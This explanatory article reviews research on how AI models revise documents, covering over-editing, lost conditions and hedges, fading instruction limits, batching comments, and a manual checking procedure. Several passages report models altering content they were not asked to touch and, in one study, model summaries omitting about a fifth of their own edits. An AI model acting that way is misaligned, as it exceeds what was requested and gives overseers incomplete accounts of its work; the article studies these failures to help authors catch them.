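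Models may replace text because it doesn't resemble their own. *CROCODIL* (2026) tested this with functions of 20 to 200 lines in the programming language Rust. One model wrote each function, and then either the same model or another one edited it as requested. In 14 of 16 pairings, the editing model changed more of the other model's code than of its own, although the difference was statistically significant in only seven. The study did not test human drafts, but a human's draft is always text the model didn't write, so this cause would affect every revision.

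Companies train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that this may favour text that convinces most readers over text that stays close to one writer's views. That could explain why the essays became more emotional and more analytical, but they didn't test this explanation.

Zhu, Lim and Kan tested whether a different reward changes the behaviour. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many repairs and learns from a score for each. A repair that passed the tests scored 0.1 minus its excess, and a failed repair scored −0.2, so a correct repair with an excess above 0.3 scored lower than a failure. On kinds of fault that were not in the training data, the trained model passed 78.2% of tasks with an excess of 0.050. When rewarded only for passing the tests, it passed 73.5% with an excess of 0.189.

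Training the model to copy the smallest repairs worked far less well. The resulting model repaired 93% of functions with familiar kinds of fault but only 46% of those with new kinds, and its score on a general coding test fell by 14.9 percentage points. The model trained by reinforcement learning kept its general ability. It also made smaller edits when repairing real faults in Java programs, although it repaired only about 7% of them. Ke, Zhang and colleagues also rewarded small, correct edits in *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026), and report less over-editing and more accurate repairs.

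These experiments show that training can reduce over-editing, at least in code, but they don't show that ordinary training causes it. Applying the same method to prose would be harder because the reward depends on knowing the smallest correct change. A program could work that out for a comment like C1, where the reviewer supplied the number, but for a comment like C3 someone would first have to decide how cautious the sentence should be.

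## Are stated limits and conditions kept?

A revision can break a limit stated in the request or lose a condition that appears only in the draft. The clinic author's request set a 90-word maximum and said the recommendation must not change, but only the draft said that a nurse must be able to answer replies. The model can lose that condition when it edits the sentence containing it. A word count will reveal a broken length limit, but a lost condition is harder to notice because the sentence usually still reads well without it.

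### Required changes and protected content

OfficeEditBench, the test that Wu and Wu ran on office files, checks for both kinds of loss. It has 170 tasks, and the results from September 2026 cover three products (WorkBuddy, Doubao and Codex), which makes 510 outcomes. Each task has a contract that lists what must change and what must stay the same:

t(Ŵ) = 1 for every required change t

q(Ŵ) ≡ q(W₀) for every protected item q

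W₀ stands for the original files and Ŵ for the edited ones. Each t is a check that returns 1 if the edited files contain a required change. Each q picks out one protected item, such as a paragraph or a formula, and ≡ means the old and new versions match under that task's comparison rule, which doesn't always require identical files.

A contract for the clinic report would check that the number 1,840 is present and would protect the recommendation and the nurse condition. The faulty revision would pass the number check, and it would fail on the nurse condition only if the contract's writer had thought to protect that condition.

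Wu and Wu give a task a score of 1 if it passes every check and 0 if it fails any. They also report a partial score out of 100. Easy tasks involve small edits to one file, and medium tasks involve business edits that may affect linked charts or text. Each hard task involves a spreadsheet of at least 160,000 rows, more than 100 slides and a document of roughly 90 to 100 pages, and the changes must agree across all three.

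| Tier | Measure | WorkBuddy | Doubao | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | Passed every check | 43 of 50 | 29 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Easy | Mean partial score | 91.6 | 63.6 | 98.4 |
| Medium | Passed every check | 37 of 70 | 35 of 70 | 44 of 70 |
| Medium | Mean partial score | 82.4 | 78.4 | 89.0 |
| Hard | Passed every check | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Hard | Mean partial score | 45.9 | 43.5 | 51.3 |

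Under all-or-nothing scoring, a product can do a lot of useful work and still fail. On the hard tier, each complete set of files from Doubao and Codex had to pass 34 to 63 checks. A product with an independent 95% chance of passing each check would pass all 34 only 17% of the time and all 63 only 4% of the time. On one hard task, WorkBuddy put the approved figure into both the workbook and the chart and scored 90 out of 100, but still failed.

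The strict score isn't the only reason for the zeros, because no product made every required change on any hard task, even before Wu and Wu checked for damage to the rest of the files. The partial scores on this tier are also less impressive than they look, since preservation counts for 20 of the 100 points and an assistant that returned the files untouched would score 20.

Partial scores can also hide damage. To test their program, Wu and Wu took correct solutions to the 50 easy tasks and added one unrelated change to each. These files still scored 90 on average.

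The medium tier best shows how often a product does what was asked but damages something else. WorkBuddy made all the required changes in 45 tasks but failed eight of them (18%) because it also altered protected content or structure. Codex made all the required changes in 49 tasks and failed five (10%) for the same reason.

Some of these failures may not matter to a user. Codex made every requested change on the easy tier, and all eight of its failures occurred because a hidden worksheet had become visible. Doubao failed 19 of the 20 easy slide tasks, but the program had stopped matching old objects to new ones after a structural check failed, so nobody knows whether the slides' content was right.

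Wu and Wu warn that their automatic verdicts don't show whether a person would accept a file. In one task, Codex entered the exact approved value in a chart and failed because the reference answer was rounded. In another, its notes correctly excluded cancelled flights but lacked the exact Chinese phrase that the checking program searched for. No independent reviewers have checked the verdicts, and the program could also have accepted bad files. Wu and Wu also lack records showing that the products had equal working budgets and numbers of attempts, so the table doesn't reliably show which product is best.

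### How an edit can remove a condition

While changing a payment deadline, WorkBuddy removed the requirement for a compliant invoice. The new deadline was correct in both a paragraph and a table, but the requirement was missing from both. A reader could conclude that payment was due even if the supplier had never sent a proper invoice. This error is closer to the clinic author's problem than a worksheet becoming visible is.

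WorkBuddy scored zero on this task, so it received no partial credit for the deadline. Doubao and Codex each scored 25 and also failed, but Wu and Wu don't report whether either system lost the same requirement. Wu and Wu chose the case as an illustration, so it can't show how often conditions disappear.

This loss occurs in a sentence that a comment required the model to edit, whereas the faulty clinic revision weakened the nurse condition in a sentence that no comment required the model to touch. Suppose a reviewer asks the clinic author to say when adoption could begin, and the model replaces "Adoption makes sense only if a nurse can answer replies" with "Adoption makes sense from April". Telling the model to leave every other sentence alone would not have preserved the condition, because the comment required an edit to that sentence. An author has to compare the old and new versions of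 every sentence, including those that were supposed to change.

Research on hedges gives some idea of how often models change small qualifications. Like a condition, a hedge such as "probably" limits a claim, is short, and can be removed without making the sentence ungrammatical. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and chest X-ray reports. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each new sentence expressed more certainty than the original, less, or about the same. One paraphrase gave a lung disease as the cause of a finding, although the original report had given it only as a possible explanation.

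The table shows results for three of the larger models.

| Model | Task | More certain | Less certain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | Scientific finding rewritten as news | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Scientific finding rewritten as news | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Scientific finding rewritten as news | 49.9% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | X-ray sentence paraphrased | 16.2% | 2.8% |
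| Claude Opus 4.7 | X-ray sentence paraphrased | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | X-ray sentence paraphrased | 15.5% | 3.1% |

The paraphrases are more relevant to revision than the news rewrites, because journalists often use bolder language on purpose. The models still changed the certainty of about a fifth to a quarter of the X-ray sentences, mostly by increasing it. These rates apply to sentences that a model rewrites completely, but a model applying a comment can copy most of the draft unchanged. The judgments are also subjective, and human annotators agreed only weakly with one another. GPT-5.4 mini, however, matched their average judgment better than a typical annotator did.

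Explicit instructions helped only partly. Belem and colleagues told five smaller models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. The share of scientific paraphrases with altered certainty fell from 51% to 40%. The bias towards confidence mostly disappeared, as increases in certainty became about as common as decreases. An author who tells a model to keep "probably" therefore still has reason to check that the word, or an equivalent, is there.

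### Which limits are lost most easily?

Length limits seem to be among the hardest to keep. In *ConInstruct*, He and colleagues also tested models on instructions without conflicts. Models met length requirements least often of the six types tested, probably because every sentence affects the length.

Models can also break other limits when the prompt includes a second task. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, took writing tasks with a single limit each, such as a required final phrase or a ban on commas, and added a second task to the same prompt. The second task was a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, one or more arithmetic problems, or a news article to summarise. Programs checked whether the whole answer kept to the limit. Without a second task, the three models (o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B) kept to it 86% to 89% of the time. Adding one lowered compliance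 by 1 to 20 percentage points.

Adding a second task made the models much worse at meeting requirements due at the end of the answer. When that task was one arithmetic problem, DeepSeek's success rate at ending with a required phrase fell by 50 points, and the other two models' rates fell by 17. Prohibitions were hardly affected: no model became worse at avoiding forbidden words, and only DeepSeek became worse at avoiding commas, by 11 points. There were only six prompts for each type of limit, so the exact figures mean little.

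Mittal suggests that a model can apply a prohibition to every word as it writes, but has to remember a required ending until much later. This is plausible, but some failures may have another explanation. In one, o4-mini had to finish a rap song with "Peace!" and put no words after it, then summarize an article. The model ended the song correctly and wrote the summary underneath. The program counted this as a failure because "Peace!" was no longer at the end of the answer, although many readers would think the limit applied only to the song. Mittal inspected 187 failures in which the model had done the second task correctly, and 44 were of this kind.

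The same ambiguity can arise in a revision. If the clinic author says the text must end with the recommendation and also asks for a list of unapplied comments, the model may put the list after the report. The author would probably accept that, but a program that checks the last sentence of the answer would count it as an error.

Mittal found that a second task barely affected how well models kept to word limits. This is compatible with the length results of He and colleagues, who measured how often models succeeded at all, not how much worse they became when they had more to do. A model can be bad at controlling length and get no worse when its workload grows. Some limits in *ConInstruct* were also harder to meet, because they required an exact number of sentences or a narrow range of words instead of just setting a maximum.

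### Limits that fade during a conversation

An author may state a limit once and then keep revising in the same chat. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested whether models still follow a limit many messages later. They took limits, mostly on style, format and length, from real conversations and built 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns, where a turn is one request and its answer. They tested 11 models and used another model to judge each answer.

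With one limit stated at the start, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. With three limits stated at the start, it fell by 38%. When the simulated user began with one limit and added two more later, it fell by 63%. This last figure exaggerates how much worse the models got at following a given limit, because they had one limit to follow on the first turn and three on the last. But once all three limits were in force, accuracy was lower than when all three were stated at the start, so adding limits gradually seemed to make them harder to follow.

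Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best overall. Its accuracy fell by up to 12% with one limit, 25% with three limits given at the start and 40% with three that accumulated. In both settings with three limits, it followed all of them in fewer than 60% of its final answers. The test did not include the largest models from the leading companies, which may do better.

When a conversation became too long for a model to read in full, Canaverde and colleagues dropped the oldest part, which could have contained the limit. This could explain some of the decline. But they also ran conversations in which every limit in force had appeared within the previous 15 turns, and average accuracy still fell by 27%. A smaller concern is that the judge wrongly failed about 12% of the compliant answers in a separate check. The true accuracy is therefore probably somewhat higher, but this alone wouldn't explain a steady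 decline.

### Does repeating a limit help?

In SEQUOR, accuracy returned to its starting level whenever the user replaced an old limit with a new one, and then fell faster than before. This suggests that models follow a limit better when it was stated recently, so repeating the limits with each new request might help an author.

Epstein, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *MMMT-IF*, had already tested whether repeating instructions helps. In conversations about images, they introduced up to six rules on the form of the answers, such as starting every sentence with a certain letter. When they repeated all the rules at the end of the input, the average share followed rose from 47% to 74% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 65% to 86% for GPT-4o and from 77% to 97% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models could follow most of the rules but had trouble finding them in a long conversation.

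In Mittal's newer results, the three models kept to the limit even more often, 90% to 100% of the time, with a format that put the limit under a heading in capitals and ended with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions. The reminder may explain only a little of the improvement, because this format also removed the original writing task. The models therefore had less to do, and there was no doubt about which part of the answer the limit applied to.

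A second experiment by Mittal supports this reading, because only the reminder sentence changed. With one to five limits in a prompt, the reminder raised the share of answers that met all of them by just 2 to 6 percentage points on average. Results for individual combinations of model and prompt varied widely. For DeepSeek with five limits, the reminder lowered the success rate by 30 points when the prompt included one arithmetic problem and raised it by 30 points when there were three. Each of these rates came from only ten prompts, so much of the variation is probably due to chance.

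The wording of the reminder may explain why it helped much less than in 2024. Epstein and colleagues repeated the rules, whereas Mittal only told the model to follow the instructions above. Mittal recommends a separate reminder for each limit but didn't test this. For the clinic report, the author could end the request with "Use at most 90 words, do not change the last sentence, and keep the condition that a nurse must be able to answer replies." This takes little effort and also makes the nurse condition a stated limit, but the author has to notice that the condition needs protecting.

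## Is it safer to give comments all at once or one at a time?

An author who worries that a model will skip some comments in a long list could send them one at a time, each with the latest version of the text. Harada and colleagues found that models follow an instruction more reliably when it comes alone.

However, every extra round gives the model another chance to damage the text. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of weakening the nurse condition each time it revises the clinic report. If it applies ten comments in ten separate requests, the chance of weakening the condition at least once is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%. A single request containing all ten comments probably carries more than a 3% risk because it needs more edits, but its risk would have to be nearly nine times as high to match that of the separate requests.

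Separate requests also hide conflicts. If the author sends C2 and then C3, the model might change "probably" to "clearly" and then "clearly" to "may". It has followed both requests, so it has no obvious reason to report a conflict, and C2 leaves no trace in the final text. Keeping both requests in one chat lets the model see the conflict, but only after it has applied the first comment. Comments can also depend on each other without conflicting. If the model applies C4 first, a later comment about costs could lead it to use "missed appointments" again in a new sentence. An early edit could also use up the spare words that a later one needs.

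No published experiment seems to compare the two methods using the same text and the same comments. The indirect evidence favours fewer rounds.

### Reports revised over several rounds

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. Each agent wrote a report on a research question and then revised it in response to feedback. The questions came with expert checklists of the points a good report should cover, averaging between 13 and 26 points per question.

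The researchers also used the checklists to create the feedback. For a content request, they picked a point that the report had not fully covered, and GPT-4.1 mini turned it into a natural-sounding message. Format requests asked for changes such as a glossary or more subheadings. A third kind of message only told the agent to reflect on its report and revise it. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 content and format requests and found nearly all of them realistic and specific to the report.

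A language model then marked each revised report against the checklist. The table shows how often the agents fully covered the requested point, and what share of the points that were already at least partly covered got worse.

| Agent | Requested point covered | Points damaged by a content request | Points damaged by a format request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 93.6% | 29.7% | 14.8% |
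| Sonar Deep Research | 92.6% | 34.3% | 27.8% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93.0% | 38.6% | 23.9% |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.5% | 23.2% |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | 14.0% |

The agents nearly always added what the feedback asked for, but often lost more than they added. After a content request, four of the five agents produced reports that scored lower for coverage on all three sets of questions. Format requests also caused losses, although they didn't require content changes. For example, when feedback asked for more varied sentence lengths in an article about the software company Palantir, the revision dropped a paragraph, including the point that the company's early revenue came mainly from government contracts.

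These losses don't seem to be grading errors. Two of the researchers checked 30 cases in which a revision had damaged a point and agreed with about 96% of the model's judgements of the old and new reports.

Chen and colleagues also sent up to three content requests in a row on 75 of the questions. The agents continued to satisfy about 90% of the latest requests but did not reliably preserve their earlier fixes. After the third request, Sonar's reports satisfied only 66% of all the requests so far, even though the earlier ones remained in the conversation. For three of the agents, the damage per round fell from 33% to 21% on average. But by the last round, every agent's coverage was still 9 to 26 points lower than if it had made every requested change and damaged nothing.

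In the experiment that came closest to testing a batch, Chen and colleagues asked for several missing points in one message. The agents still covered most of the requested points, and they damaged a smaller share of the others as the number of requests grew. Sending the same points separately would have exposed the report to damage several times. This is the best available evidence for batching, but the study didn't compare one message of three requests with three messages of one request each. Part of the drop in damage may also come from how it was measured. A point that the report partly covered could be both requested and counted among the points at risk, and an agent is unlikely to make a point worse when asked to improve it. The requests were also never deliberately contradictory.

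These rates of damage are probably higher than they would be in ordinary editing with a current model, because the agents can search for new material while revising and several ran on small models. But in a trial with ten questions, OpenAI's agent running on o3, a stronger model, still damaged 19% of the covered points after a content request.

### Twenty edits to the same document

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how well documents survive a long series of edits. Their test, DELEGATE-52, has 310 work environments across 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains a real document, five to ten editing tasks, and some related files that the tasks don't require.

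Every task comes with its inverse. For example, a model first splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. If s is the original document, σ is the edit and σ⁻¹ is its inverse, then a perfect model produces

σ⁻¹(σ(s)) = s

This means the researchers can score a model by comparing the final document with the original, without writing a correct answer for every edit. They wrote a separate comparison program for each field because general similarity scores missed important errors. For example, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't change the recipe program's score, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score considerably.

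Laban and colleagues tested 19 models on ten of these round trips in a row (20 interactions). Each interaction was a new session with no record of the earlier ones. The table shows how much of the original document four of the models preserved.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
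| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The best three models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. Python code was the only one of the 52 fields in which most models preserved at least 98% of the content. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in 11 fields.

About 80% of the total loss came from a few large failures, round trips that lowered the score by at least ten points. GPT-5.4 had failed this way in 14% of its runs after two interactions and in 55% after 20, so an author who finds no damage in the first few rounds can't assume that later rounds will be safe. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it, which is harder to notice because the text doesn't get shorter.

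Longer documents degraded more. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 60% of those of about 10,000. Removing unneeded files raised its average score from 71.5% to 77.8%, which is a reason to attach only the files a revision requires.

Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. These could have helped the models change one passage without rewriting the rest, but scores fell by about six points on average. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the four, fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. It still wrote out files itself in about half of its edits, and the older models did so more often. Having tools wasn't enough, but the result doesn't show what happens when a model must use them to make small replacements. The researchers note that better designed agents might score higher.

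DELEGATE-52 measures whether the original content comes back after an edit is reversed, not how well the model made the requested change, so these results don't show that a report loses a quarter of its content after 20 reviewer comments. A model can score highly by making a poor edit that is easy to reverse. GPT-5.4 classified 16.7% of a sample of the edits as attempting only part of the instruction. A low score doesn't show whether the error came from the edit or from the attempt to reverse it.

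The DELEGATE-52 tasks also differ from most reviewer comments. Reviewers often ask an author to delete a paragraph or soften a claim, and they don't expect a later instruction to restore the old text. Many of the tasks reorganise a whole document, which Laban and colleagues found harder for models than local changes. A comment like C1, which only adds a number, should do less damage.

No scores seem to have been published for models from late 2026. OpenAI's models improved from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, so current models may well lose less.

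### Rewriting the text or replacing passages

When a model writes out the whole text again, it can change sentences that no comment addresses. If it instead returns only the revised sentences and a program inserts them, the rest of the text stays identical. The five comments on the clinic report address only its first five sentences, so this method would leave the nurse condition and the recommendation unchanged.

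*Reviser* (2026) compares rewriting the text with outputting only the changes, using very small models of 100 million and 300 million parameters. The two versions at each size were trained on the same data but started from different models. On a mixed set of editing tasks, the version that outputs only the changes scored 7.2 points higher at the smaller size and 4.5 points higher at the larger one on SARI, which measures how well a model adds, deletes and keeps the right words. It also matched the reference answer exactly about twice as often.

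The version that outputs changes gained most of its lead on tasks that asked for more neutral wording, where the rewriting version changed words it should have kept. But an unchanged copy of the text scored 69.1 on these tasks, slightly more than the version that outputs changes did at either size. That version also left most texts nearly unchanged when asked to paraphrase them. It therefore preserved the text partly by changing less, so an author who switches to targeted replacements should check for comments where the model changed too little.

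Small edits can also leave a document inconsistent. In *DocOps* (2026), a test of AI agents on office documents, agents often made plausible local changes but did not account for the document as a whole. In one case, an agent edited individual pages of a PDF but left outdated or misplaced parts in the finished file. Other edits damaged formulas, tables or heading levels. Rereading the file was not enough to catch such errors, because the agents did not make the precise checks the task required.

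### Editors trained for small changes

Another option is a model trained specifically to edit. In *Bridging the Editing Gap in LLMs*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained three small models, called FineEdit, on more than 30,000 editing tasks covering Wikipedia articles, scientific papers in LaTeX, computer code and database commands. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how closely a text matches a reference version on a scale from 0 to 1.

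The best version, FineEdit-Pro, scored 0.92 on single requests but 0.83 when it applied several in a row, each to the output of the last. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score fell from 0.83 to 0.58. FineEdit-Pro's score fell from 0.85 to 0.70 on Wikipedia text but hardly changed on code.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the decline to errors that carry over from one round to the next. This is plausible, but no model received the same requests in one message, so the experiment can't separate the effect of those errors from the effect of having more changes to make. The requests were also generated not to contradict each other, which removes one of the main reasons for giving a model all of them at once.

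The high scores partly reflect how much of the text stayed the same. *HyperEdit* (2025) uses a version of BLEU that focuses on the differences between texts in its test with successive requests. FineEdit-Pro scored only 0.21, compared with 0.18 for Llama 3.2 3B, a general-purpose model. FineEdit's training therefore seems to help more with preserving text than with making the right changes.

It may also encourage a model to follow instructions too literally. One request was to replace "Falcon" with "Captain America" in a sentence describing the character Sam Wilson as "formerly the Falcon". FineEdit-Pro wrote "formerly the Captain America", which makes the sentence false. Zeng and colleagues marked this as correct and marked Gemini's answer, which kept "Falcon", as wrong. Gemini had failed to carry out the request, but an author would have wanted a warning that the edit would make the sentence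 false.

*XtraGPT* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) limits the damage an edit can do by confining it to one paragraph. The writer selects a paragraph of a scientific paper and says how to improve it. The model can read the whole paper but returns only a new version of that paragraph, which the writer accepts, changes or rejects. The researchers trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 140,000 pairs of instructions and revisions from 7,000 papers. An automatic judge rated the 7-billion-parameter version level with GPT-4o mini and the largest version higher.

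The researchers tested one request at a time because they expect the writer to check each result before making the next request. Their results can't show how much damage would build up if the writer skipped these checks. The checks appear necessary, since three human judges gave GPT-4o mini's revisions an average of 3.81 out of 5 for following instructions but only 3.04 for whether they would accept the revision.

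This arrangement works well for a comment on one paragraph but badly for comments that affect several. To apply C4 to a long report, the author would have to find and submit every paragraph that contained the old term. If a correction to a figure made a conclusion elsewhere wrong, the model couldn't fix that conclusion even if it noticed the problem.

### Checking each change against the original

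A second model can check the edits before the author sees them. *Science or Slop?* introduces a system that does this for AI-generated papers. A program finds common weaknesses, such as repeated passages and tables that the text never discusses, and a language model edits the paper to fix them. A reviewing model then compares each changed paragraph with the previous version, the original paper, and the experiment's results and code. If these sources don't support a change, the system restores the previous version. It repeats the process for up to three rounds.

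The check prevented some losses that a score for the repairs would not have measured. In one paper that repeated a sentence from its abstract, both the full system and a simpler revision method removed the repetition, but the simpler method also removed four citations that the full system kept.

The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The table shows how much the system's output still differed from human-written papers on the measured weaknesses (lower is better), and how often a round failed the checks for preserving material such as citations and reported numbers.

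| Version of the system | Remaining difference | Rounds that failed a preservation check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guidance and locations, no review | 0.11 | 23% |
| Review only | 0.30 | 17% |
| Full system | 0.17 | 0% |

The version without review came closest to the human papers on the measured weaknesses, but its edits often damaged the paper. Review alone didn't prevent damage either, so the checker seems to work best when the editor is also told where to make changes and what they should achieve. The full system's perfect result covers only citations and numbers, so a claim could have lost a condition without being detected. The experiment also doesn't show how well the system would apply reviewers' comments, because it repaired general weaknesses instead.

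The checker can be more accurate when it is given only the differences between the original and edited text. Zeng and colleagues used a language model to select good examples for training FineEdit. People judged 85% of its selections correct when it was given the full edited text, and 94% when it was given a list of the differences instead. Each figure comes from 100 examples.

If an author revises over several rounds, each check should compare the latest version with the first draft. Suppose one round changes "only if a nurse can answer replies" to "if a nurse can answer replies", and the next to "ideally where a nurse can answer replies". Each change looks fairly small on its own, but together they turn a requirement into a preference.

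How much the system restores also matters. The clinic report is a single paragraph, so rejecting the whole paragraph because of edit 9 would also lose the correct number of patients. For a short text, it makes more sense to accept or reject changes sentence by sentence.

### Planning the edits first

Chen, Li and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the damage to their reports. In the first, GPT-4.1 turned the feedback into a step-by-step edit plan, and they gave the agent this plan and told it to make only the listed changes. In the second, a separate language model with a search tool revised the report in place of the agent that wrote it. The table shows the share of covered points that each method damaged.

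| Agent and type of request | Neither remedy | Edit plan | Separate editor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Deep Research, content | 29.6% | 16.1% | 10.7% |
| OpenAI Deep Research, format | 19.1% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| DR Tulu, content | 25.6% | 14.1% | 9.5% |
| DR Tulu, format | 13.1% | 12.1% | 12.6% |

For content requests, the plan nearly halved the damage, and the separate editor reduced it further. Neither helped much with format requests. The plan came with an instruction to preserve everything else, and such instructions also reduced over-editing in code, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from the plan itself.

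The remedies did not protect the citations in OpenAI's reports. After a content request, the share of cited claims that their sources supported fell by 22 percentage points without a remedy, 26 with the plan and 30 with the separate editor. A report can therefore keep more of its content and still become less reliable, so an author should check the sources separately.

In these tests, each plan covered a single request. With a batch of comments, a plan could also reveal conflicts before the model changes anything. The author could give the model all five clinic comments and ask it to list the sentences each one affects and any comments that conflict. After the author decides between C2 and C3, the model could return replacements for the first five sentences. The model would still have every comment, which is the main advantage of a batch, but it wouldn't have to rewrite the whole report.

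For a long paper with dozens of comments, the author could still plan all the changes together but apply them in a few groups, keeping comments that affect the same passage in the same group. Terminology changes such as C4 should come last, so that later edits can't bring back the old term. No experiment seems to have tested this combination, but it would need far fewer rounds than sending each comment separately.

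## How can people check a revision by hand?

An author who asked the model for an edit plan can also use it to check the finished text. The author can match each request to its edits to find requests the model missed or only partly applied, then look for over-editing by checking for edits that match no request.

### The procedure

1. Split the comments into single requests and give each one a row in a table. Keep the reviewer's reason with the request, such as the small number of clinics in C3, because it helps to show whether an edit meets the request.
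2. Mark the conflicts and standing limits before reading the revision. "The text-message reminder service clearly reduces non-attendance" reads like a settled fact, so an author who sees that sentence first may forget that one reviewer wanted the opposite.
3. List the claims and conditions that must survive, including those that no comment mentions. In the clinic report, these include the nurse condition and the fall from 12% to 9%. In a long paper, it helps to search for words such as "only", "unless" and "probably".
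4. Compare the draft with the revision and link each edit to every request it serves. Then decide whether the linked edits fully meet the request.
5. Examine the edits with no request and the requests with no edit. Some need no correction, because a requested change made the edit necessary or the draft already met the request.

For the faulty clinic revision, some of the rows would look like this, with the edits numbered as before.

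| Request or protected item | Noted before reading | Edits | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | Needs the number 1,840 | 3 | Met |
| C3 | Conflicts with C2; only four clinics took part | None | Omission and unflagged conflict |
| C4 | Applies in three places | 2, 5 | Partial application |
| Nurse condition | Must remain a requirement | 9 | Weakened |
| No request | – | 12 | Over-editing that strengthens a claim |

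Besides the ten edits already described, the revision contains two small ones that are easy to overlook. Edit 11 turned "of bookings" into "of all bookings". Edit 12 turned "those who got no answer often missed their appointments" into "unanswered replies often ended in missed appointments". The new wording comes closer to saying that the lack of an answer caused patients to stay away, although it sounds like polish. Including these two edits lowers the revision's edit precision from 50% to 42%, because only five of the twelve edits served a comment.

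Some researchers already keep tables like this. In *Supporting Reviewing Reviews*, Au Yeung, Stark and colleagues interviewed 14 authors in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, about how they had handled the reviews of two earlier papers. One PhD candidate gave every remark its own row, with columns for the reviewer, her own short interpretation, a category and a proposed fix. Other authors marked up a copy of the reviews, or drafted their reply to the reviewers first and used it as a plan. One professor said "It's easy to miss something," and so still went back through the reviews at the end to check that the reply covered each item.

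Splitting comments also seems to help AI systems. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to automating research, describes a system from *Paper2Rebuttal* (2026) that drafts replies to reviewers. The system splits the comments into single concerns and looks up literature for each, which raised its scores for coverage and specificity by up to 0.78 and 1.33 points. The lookup may explain part of the gain, and the improvement in replies doesn't necessarily carry over to revisions.

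A model can help find the requests in a long review. Ruan and colleagues had Llama 2 70B, now an old model, pick out the sentences that might call for a change. It found 98% of them, but about a quarter of the sentences it picked contained no request. Picking too many sentences is better than missing some at this step, because an author can quickly delete an unneeded row but might not notice an omission in the revision if its row is missing.

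Linking edits to requests is harder than finding the requests. In the papers that Ruan and colleagues studied, about 18% of the explicit suggestions led to edits in more than one sentence. Two annotators linked requests to edits in eight papers, and their agreement was 0.68 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on finding and classifying the requests was somewhat higher, at 0.75. The scientists who revised these papers were free to leave requests undone, but when an author has told a model to apply every comment, each request with no edit needs an explanation.

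The author should look for that explanation in the text as well as in the model's account of its changes. Li, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSupervision*, tested whether models can tell if a revision resolved a reviewer's concern. They point out that a reply to reviewers may overstate a change or address only part of the concern. When Ruan and colleagues gave GPT-4 a full list of the edits in each of 42 papers, its summaries still left out 21% of them, compared with about 1% for human-written summaries. Newer models may do better, but a model reporting on its own revision usually has no such list.

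### Labelling edits by action and purpose

Researchers who study revision label each edit by its action (what happened to the text) and its purpose. In the scheme Ruan and colleagues use, the main actions are adding, deleting and modifying, but a writer can also merge or split sentences. The table shows the five purposes and how common each was among 11,648 sentence edits in 314 papers.

| Purpose | What the edit does | Share of edits | Example from the clinic revision |
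| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammar | Corrects the language | 14% | None |
| Clarity | Improves the wording and keeps the meaning | 22% | "Missed appointments" to "non-attendance" |
| Fact or evidence | Adds, updates or removes information | 45% | Adding "1,840" |
| Claim | Changes a statement, opinion or aim of the author | 15% | "Only if" to "ideally where" |
| Other | Anything else, such as a new section title | 3% | None |

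An author can use these labels to decide where to look first. Scientists never added or deleted a whole sentence just to improve the language, so a new or missing sentence, like the one about "potential benefits" in edit 10, is worth checking closely. Modified sentences are harder to sort because the change can serve any of the purposes.

People need practice to apply the labels consistently. Ruan and colleagues gave six master's students 15 hours of training, and on five practice papers their agreement was only 0.40. After the students discussed their disagreements and common mistakes, agreement rose to 0.75 on the first batch of papers and 0.78 over the whole collection. A colleague who helps the clinic author for an afternoon would probably be less consistent.

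Annotators often confused claims with facts, because authors phrase opinions as facts or put both in one sentence. This does little harm when checking a revision, since changing either one changes the meaning. Mistaking a changed claim for a clarity edit is more serious. Llama 2 70B often labelled changes of meaning as clarity edits, and it recognised only about 1% of the 297 modified sentences in which the author had changed a claim. An author who read only the edits that the model marked as changes to claims would miss nearly all the changed claims.

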